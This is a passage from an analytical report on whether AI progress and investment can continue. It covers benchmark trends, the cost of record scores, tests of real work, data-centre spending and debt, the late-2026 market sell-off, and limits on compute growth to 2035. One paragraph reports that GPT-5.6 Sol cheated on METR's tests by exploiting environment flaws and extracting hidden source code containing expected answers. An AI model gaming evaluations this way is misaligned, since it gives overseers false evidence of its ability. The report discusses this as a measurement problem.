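The newest results are hard to interpret. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. But The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more, so METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. The 95% range for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein had warned readers to take the large error margins on an earlier result seriously.

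Cheating makes these measurements even less reliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol slightly behind a model released in February, so the same test could be used to argue that progress has stalled or that it has accelerated sharply, depending on how cheating is counted.

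Other evidence suggests that real ability at long tasks kept growing. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Epoch AI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. Rebuilding an existing program suits AI because the original shows exactly what the copy should do.

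### The price of higher scores

A record score is less impressive if it comes mainly from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this by comparing two regressions. In the first, a model's score depends only on its date. In the second, it also depends on the cost of running the benchmark, so the date's effect reflects only progress at a constant price. They converted scores to log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), because a score cannot exceed 100%.

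On GPQA Diamond, the record rose by 1.00 log-odds a year, while progress at constant cost was 0.68. Starting from a score of 50%, a year of progress would lead to 73% at the first rate and 66% at the second. Higher spending would account for about a third of the record's growth. Its share was only about a tenth on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

The result for GPQA Diamond is less certain than it appears. Only seven models set the record during the period, and controlling for price within that group did not change the trend. The cost-adjusted trend for SWE-bench Verified is based on only 13 observations. Still, the direction is plausible, because the cost of record performance rose between threefold and 18-fold a year.

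The price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold each year, so ordinary products soon offered performance that had been expensive when it set a record. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. Better models are not always slower or more expensive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The figures from *The Price of Progress* suggest that scores would keep rising if budgets stopped growing, though more slowly.

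### Performance on real work

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI agents several of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. The group then assembled 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that topped the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

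Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and its staff set the standard themselves. But two larger tests point the same way:

- The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes a freelance project to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index was launched. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.
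- AA-Briefcase simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Fable 5 led the field but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, as The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports.

The first result is low but reflects a sixfold improvement, so it is poor evidence of a stall. Scoring rules matter a great deal, because a model that satisfies two thirds of the criteria may save an expert hours, or may produce work that takes just as long to check and repair. Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would leave room for doubt, because its projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that success on such projects would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

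Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

National productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Epoch AI calculates that official figures understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, but the missing value comes mostly from Nvidia's chip designs rather than from people working faster with AI. Productivity can grow slowly even while models improve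 rapidly if firms take years to reorganise around them. Slow growth still gives investors a reason to worry, because they need customers who benefit from AI.

### What a score can measure

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why AI's progress on benchmarks outpaces its economic effects. Benchmark designers base the difficulty on what earlier AI systems could do rather than on what a job requires. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

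AI capability has no natural unit. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that a benchmark can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them. An increase from 90% to 95% might be trivial or might make a new use possible. The ECI's scale is also arbitrary, according to Globaia, which republishes the data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale would preserve the ranking of every model but could make the acceleration since 2024 look larger or disappear. METR measures its horizons in hours, a familiar unit, but going from one hour to two need not be as hard as going from 16 to 32.

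Rankings are still enough to rule out a complete stall. Newer models kept beating older ones throughout 2025 and 2026, and solved problems that no earlier model could. The claim that progress has accelerated is less certain because it requires a reliable scale for the size of each improvement, although three of the four measures Epoch AI examined show acceleration.

Benchmarks will also become less useful for detecting any slowdown, because scores flatten as they approach 100% whether or not models keep improving. FrontierMath's hardest tier already has almost no room for higher scores. The quality of the tests varies too. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart. Tests of real work leave much more room for higher scores, but they are slow and expensive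 to run because people have to grade the results.

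## Financial data: investment, revenue and the risk of a crash

AI models kept improving through 2026, so pessimists cannot yet point to a stall in capabilities as the reason investors will stop funding AI, which is the last step in their argument. Investors could still leave because AI earns too little for what it costs, or because borrowing becomes too expensive. By early December, AI shares had fallen sharply and some indebted companies were struggling, although the industry's spending and revenue had recently set records.

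### The financial loop

The financial loop has four links. A better model attracts more customers or lets its developer charge more. The extra revenue pays for some investment directly and helps developers raise the rest from shareholders and lenders. Developers, and the cloud companies that rent computing power to them, spend this money on chips and data centres. With more computing power, developers can train a better model and serve more people.

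Any of these links can break. Better models may bring in little money if rivals sell adequate ones for much less. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, expects this competition from cheap Chinese models. Investors can stop providing capital while revenue is still growing, if interest rates rise or they decide that they have paid too much. Investment also fails to add computing power when local governments refuse permits or builders finish late. The last link, from computing power to better models, has held so far.

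Slower growth alone can also disrupt the loop, because companies buy equipment to meet growth in demand. Suppose the industry needs $2 of equipment for every $1 of annual revenue. If revenue rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, it buys $100 billion of new equipment. If revenue then rises to $175 billion the next year, it buys only $50 billion. Revenue has grown 17%, but equipment orders have halved. Chip makers are therefore more exposed to a slowdown than the developers who use their chips.

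### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. All four companies planned to spend more in 2026 than they had expected in January:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
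|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The October total was slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion when other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. If they keep to their plans, spending in that quarter will be about the same as in the third, when it rose 22%.

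These totals are only a rough measure of investment in AI. They include spending unrelated to AI, and companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building their own (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Nvidia receives much of this money. For the quarter that ended in October, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion.

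secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, also contains less reassuring figures. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion. Sales to the largest cloud companies came to $60.1 billion, and the figures imply that these grew by only about 71%. Nvidia therefore increasingly depends on the first group, which includes heavily indebted firms. Nvidia also forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter just reported. Nvidia is still preparing for more growth, and raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion.

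Among AI developers, Anthropic has published the most recent detailed accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. After a profit in the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, only about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

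Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk than its losses. The filing disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In June, *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) counted $375 billion of commitments and argued that Anthropic could pay for them only if it met its projection of $174 billion in annual revenue by 2029. Revenue is now $68 billion a year and would have to grow about 40% a year to reach that figure. That is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, but the commitments have more than doubled since June.

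### What the chips have to earn

Whether all this spending pays off depends on how much revenue the equipment brings in before it becomes obsolete. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, and its investors require a return of 10% a year. The level annual sum that repays them is

annual cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where P is the price of the chips, r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years. Here the annual cost is $10 billion ÷ 0.379, or about $26 billion. The company also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. If these take 40% of revenue, the remaining margin is 60%, and the company needs $26.4 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $44 billion of revenue a year.

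| Useful life | Cost of capital | Annual cost of the chips | Revenue needed at a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | $26 billion | $44 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $40 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 years | 16% | $31 billion | $51 billion |
| 3 years | 16% | $45 billion | $74 billion |

Cutting the life from five years to three raises the required revenue by about half. Raising the cost of capital from 10% to 16% adds only about a sixth. Lenders demanded about 16% from the riskiest large AI borrower in October.

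Level income is a generous assumption, because old chips have to compete with new ones. Epoch AI found that a dollar has recently bought about 49% more AI chip performance each year. If competition cuts the rent on existing chips at the same rate, it falls by a third every year, which helps AI developers but hurts whoever financed the chips. The five-year chips would then have to earn about $78 billion in their first year, because they would earn only $16 billion in their fifth. Rents may fall more slowly while computing power is scarce, but a glut would bring the decline at the worst time for owners.

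Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that equipment accounts for about two thirds of spending on a typical AI campus. At that share, the four companies' plans include roughly $490 billion of equipment in 2026, which would need about $215 billion of revenue a year for five years. Purchases in 2027 would need further revenue. Anthropic's $68 billion a year covers only part of this, and not all of it reaches the owners of the chips. But the big companies also use AI chips to improve search and advertising, and outsiders can't tell how much revenue that produces.

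Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, cites a calculation by the consultancy Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Their economic model matches the investment projected through 2027 if an AI boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. A gain of that size would justify the spending, but the match is not evidence that the boom will come.

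### Borrowed money

In the first years of the boom, the largest companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits. The Dallas Fed reported in February 2026 that they had begun turning to public and private debt. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that companies will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total.

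Much of this borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' own balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 gigawatts that costs around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, or 90% of the project's value. Lenders wanted a tenant for 20 years, but Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner. They agreed on five leases of four years each, and Meta guaranteed that if it leaves early and the buildings sell for less than an agreed minimum, it will pay the difference.

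Meta therefore bears much of the risk, but accounting rules let it leave the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet. In return, it accepted an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would probably have paid on its own debt, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds. The rating agency Moody's found that the largest cloud companies had about $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that did not appear on their balance sheets.

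Long-term debt is a poor match for equipment that ages quickly. Hyperion's bonds mature in 2049, several generations of chips from now. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) follows up on the analyst Advait Arun, who had warned that a large amount of data-centre debt would soon fall due. By the summer he was less worried about that, because developers had found a new way to finance data centres by selling bonds. He still saw a mismatch between the industry's assets and its debts, and too much dependence on a few companies.

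Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out are under the greatest strain. Minevich reports that the yield on the 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, the best known of these companies, passed 16% in October, and that Reuters put the chance of a default within five years at nearly 63%. CoreWeave's chief executive told staff that its backlog of orders was more than enough to support its debts. That may be true, but it depends on whether the customers can pay for what they ordered.

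### Circular deals

Suppliers of AI equipment also finance their customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so the chip maker has in effect paid that much for a stake it values at $10 billion. No one outside the two companies has bought anything yet. The deal is a sensible way to get a new customer started if the developer later finds paying users, but otherwise the chip maker loses both its stake and the customer.

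Guarantees have a similar effect. Minevich reports that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, and agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032. The Ohio guarantee equals about five months of Nvidia's current profit, so Nvidia could afford it today. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss its payments in a slump, when Nvidia's profits would be falling.

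Circular deals make it hard to judge how strong demand is. But they cannot explain most of the boom, because the largest cloud companies bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products and earn most of their money from other businesses. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth at both companies' cloud divisions, though some of that growth comes from AI developers that the cloud companies have funded.

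### The autumn sell-off

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The index dropped again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level.

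Chip shares did worse. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Nvidia lost more than 30%, or nearly $2 trillion, in the six weeks after its record on 6 October. Some of Nvidia's fall may have had little to do with AI demand, since Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and Congress called him to testify.

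For chip shares and the debt of companies such as CoreWeave, this was clearly a market correction. Ma lists many earlier warnings that came to nothing, including the panic over the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 and repeated alarm at Nvidia's market value. After each one, profits kept rising and shares eventually reached new records. An important difference in the autumn of 2026 was that borrowing had become more expensive. Bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, doubted that CoreWeave's troubles signalled the end of the boom, but he expected higher rates to expose the most speculative projects first.

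Investors have so far become more selective but have not left. In October the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned stock-market listing (Mathis, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, 2026). A month later, two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The first day's trading valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Swings of that size suggest that investors are very unsure what the company is worth, though they are still willing to fund it.

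### Krugman and the record boom

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, worked out what the industry's plans would cost for a Brookings conference in September 2026. He estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. American developers would complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and start on another 118 gigawatts for later years. Total investment would reach about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than any earlier American infrastructure boom:

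| Boom | Period | Average investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

Krugman replied on 29 October: "This will not happen." He predicted that developers would have to postpone or cancel many of the announced projects, partly because the plans had come to depend on enormous borrowing and lenders had begun to doubt that the borrowers would earn enough to repay them. The price of insurance against default had soared since the summer for several AI companies, especially CoreWeave but also Oracle.

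His other reason is public opposition. Most Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, not just near their homes, and builders need local permits. New York State introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. In New Mexico, Oracle ran into trouble with a huge project after officials repeatedly rejected a gas pipeline to supply its power. Quaglione (2026) estimates that American projects worth at least $85 billion had been cancelled by July. That is less than 1% of Van Nieuwerburgh's total, so opposition would have to spread much further to stop the boom by itself. Krugman instead thinks that money and politics together will greatly slow investment, and that a slowdown now might let the bubble deflate before it does more damage.

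The two economists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the cost of building what developers have planned, and he too warns that shortages of power and hardware could prevent some of it. The plans also require spending to keep rising. If the five largest companies' totals roughly represent the industry's spending in 2025 and 2026, about $9.1 trillion remains for the following six years, an average of $1.5 trillion a year and nearly double the 2026 level. So Krugman would be right even if spending only stopped growing. Even if a third of the projected investment never happened, AI investment would still match that in the railways as a share of GDP.

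Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate is uncertain as well. Zitron notes that Huang cited a cost of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt in June, about twice as much. If Huang is right, the same money will buy about half the capacity, and cancellations will become more likely.

Krugman's case does not depend on AI failing technically. He compares the AI boom with the information-technology boom of the 1990s, which changed the world even though many of its leading companies went bankrupt. By contrast, Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, predicted that the bubble would pop because the strategy of adding ever more data and computing power "must fail". The progress of models in 2026 is evidence against Storm's argument but not against Krugman's. By mid-November, the largest companies' plans and Nvidia's orders from its suppliers showed little sign of the slowdown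 Krugman expects. He gave no date or amount, so it is too early to call him wrong.

### A network model of boom and bust

A boom can end without a failed technology or an outside shock, according to a mathematical model that Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, published in February. For a single product, the model follows supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z):

dx/dt = b·z − d·x

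dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y

dz/dt = α·x·y − c·z

In the first equation, investment adds to supply, which wears out over time. In the second, demand recovers towards the market's capacity, u, while sales satisfy some of that demand. In the third, sales attract investment, which fades unless sales continue. The letters b, c, d, r and α are constant rates.

Booms and busts arise because the investment that strong sales attract keeps adding supply after customers have bought what they wanted. Demand drops, so sales and investment fall. Supply then wears out until demand has recovered, and the cycle starts again. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, the outcome depends on α, the strength of investment. With their standard values, the market never gets going if α is below 0.001, settles at a steady level if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles indefinitely if α is higher.

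The full model links many technologies in a network. When one technology grows, it enlarges the markets for its neighbours at a rate σ, much as better AI models increase demand for chips and cloud services. These links make the system less stable. With α at 0.001, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 replaces the steady level with irregular booms and busts. The cycles generally get bigger, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Networks with a few highly connected hubs become unstable sooner, which may matter for the AI industry because so many companies depend on Nvidia.

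The model is better as an illustration than as a forecast. Roman and Bertolotti chose the values to show typical behaviour and did not fit them to AI, so the model can't be used to tell which side of the threshold the industry is on. Their closest match is with sales of NFTs, digital collectibles with little practical use. The constant α sets both how strongly sales attract investment and how quickly supply satisfies demand, so raising it does not isolate the effect of overinvestment. The model also leaves out lenders and improvements in products.

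Their advice is also harder to apply than it sounds. They recommend slower investment and a wider spread of knowledge between technologies, but in the full model a higher σ can itself cause instability. They partly resolve this by arguing that open standards would spread the links more evenly and so weaken the hubs. They conclude that a new AI winter is "not inevitable" but plausible.

### From a crash to a winter

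Investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with railways and telecoms. In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank brought down more than 100 American railroads and set off a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). Railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP over a period that includes the depression and the years before and after it, so a great deal of building must have followed the crash. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fibre than they could sell, and many went bankrupt, but internet use grew every year.

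Neither technology stalled, but the companies that built the networks lost their funding for years, so both industries went through at least the financial part of a winter. An industry with a useful technology can therefore still lose funding for a long time, though the technology's usefulness makes recovery more likely. The makers of Lisp machines, whose customers had found something cheaper and better, never recovered.

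In one respect, a crash would be worse for AI than it was for railways and fibre networks, because less of the equipment would remain useful. Rails and fibre last for decades, so new owners could buy them cheaply and put them to use, whereas about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is equipment that may be obsolete in three to five years. The buildings and power connections would still be usable after a long slump, but most of the chips would not. Buyers could at least replace them with chips that offered the same performance at a much lower price.

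Demand for AI looks healthier than demand for fibre did. Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available* summarizes a talk in which the economist Shane Greenstein compared the two booms. Netscape, the leading early web browser, had some 100 million users by 1998, while OpenAI gained roughly ten times as many in little more than three years. But he added that developers have not yet built most of the applications that would justify today's spending.

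The data on private funding already show a decline. Minevich cites global AI funding of $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. A few very large deals distort such figures. Anthropic alone had raised $95 billion by early June. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $599 billion. A full year at the third-quarter pace would bring in $413 billion, which is 31% less. That would hurt start-ups badly, but it is smaller than the 50% drop that the 2023 essay on AI winters used as its threshold.

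A credit freeze could do more damage. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. The five largest spenders could still spend more than $400 billion a year without borrowing, as they did in 2025, if their other businesses held up. Falling back to that level would roughly halve their 2026 spending. If the rest of the industry made similar cuts, the drop would meet the essay's threshold for a winter, even though the five companies would still be spending four times as much as in 2020.

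## Projections: how far money, power and chip supply allow growth to 2035

AI progress could also slow without a crash. Developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, and at some point they will run short of the electricity, chips, data or money to keep up that pace. People who forecast this kind of slowdown expect growth to ease over several years while investment stays high, so the slowdown would not count as an AI winter.

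### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published in August 2024, examines which of these shortages would come first. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, which Epoch AI then took as the trend, runs would be about 4,100 times as large after six years, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

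| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | What one developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Chips equal to 20 to 400 million H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Up to about nine months for one run |

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP falls within or below every range, so Epoch AI concluded that it would probably be feasible. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

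**Power.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 gigawatts left for AI after other uses. If the leading company had a third of those 30 gigawatts and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it could use about 8 gigawatts. A single site would probably provide 5 gigawatts at most, so the company might have to spread the run across several. Distance would not be a serious obstacle, because synchronising data centres around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre takes about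 0.11 seconds. That allows 240 million updates to the model in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

**Chips.** Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were harder to expand in 2024 than the supply of silicon wafers, which was not the main shortage. Nvidia's expected output of H100s that year needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometre chips. Epoch AI assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI processors each year and that new processors would be 44% faster each year. In its median projection, one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, more than the almost 20 million needed for the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run.

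Text from the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, would support a training run of only 8 × 10^28 FLOP, so developers would need other data to reach the target. Epoch AI also included images and video, counting each image or second of video as 22 text tokens, but it considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible, which is one reason the range for data is so wide. Synthetic data could remove the limit, though generating it might take as much computation as the training itself.

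**Latency.** A network processes data layer by layer, and it has to finish one batch of examples before it starts the next. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

Adding chips doesn't shorten the minimum time per layer, because part of that time is the delay in sending signals between chips. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch improves the model very little. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimated a much lower limit. It found that moving data between and within chips starts to hold back training runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 target, although much larger batches might overcome the problem.

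### How the assumptions look in 2026

Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has slowed sharply. Epoch AI estimates that it was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia introduced the H100 in large numbers, and has been 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is within the range of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year implied by the assumptions in the 2030 analysis, so chip supply is on track. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a similar estimate from November 2026, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so developers were also getting more work out of each chip.

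The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The largest facility would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to match 20 million H100s by the end of 2030. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean the largest facility had grown about 2.2-fold a year. A developer could also combine several sites to reach 20 million.

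A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies can wait until about the start of 2028 to begin building the sites for a nine-month training run that ends in late 2030. Construction in 2026 therefore doesn't yet show whether there will be enough sites.

Power still looks like the tighter constraint. If chips become 28% more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed, selling 2.5 times as much computing power requires nearly twice as much new electricity capacity each year. Developers plan to build far more than Epoch AI expected. The plans Van Nieuwerburgh costed include 183 gigawatts of American AI campuses by 2032, and a sixth of that would supply the 30 gigawatts in the 2030 analysis. But Krugman expects developers to cut these plans.

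### Longer lead times

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if nothing ran out, because larger projects take longer to complete:

| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
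| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. Edelman and Ho expect investors to wait for the results of one project before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay every later investment decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

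The five-year delay depends heavily on how delays accumulate, since going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold increases. The delay per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Edelman and Ho themselves consider it plausible that each adds only four months, and they mention that xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

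The assumption that investors wait for results looks weaker after 2026. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so it is ordering computing power long before it knows what the current generation will earn.

Edelman and Ho's forecast is about a company's total computing power. They thought the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to training. That share can't keep rising for long. For example, if a developer uses a tenth of its research computing for training, and its total grows 2.5-fold a year, like the industry's, fivefold growth in training would double training's share every year, to 80% after three years.

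### The case for a slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025), a writer on the forum LessWrong, based his forecast on money. He compared the systems that train the leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips of the generation before the H100. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system. Computing power would thus grow 3.55-fold a year, of which better price-performance explains only about 1.4-fold.

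The rest of the growth comes from spending. Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and at the same rate of growth a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion probably impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only as price-performance improves, at 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would have increased 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

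Nesov also doubted that other methods would make up for this. He cited an experiment in which a model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original model when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With more attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original model did better. Reinforcement learning might therefore mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. The AI proofs of late 2026 make this limit seem less likely, at least in mathematics.

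He was also concerned about data. Many leading models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of the network for each token. He estimated that a very sparse model trained with the computing power of 2028 would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, far more than developers could find in natural text.

Readers raised several objections:

- One expected progress to lag behind computing power, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If computing growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.
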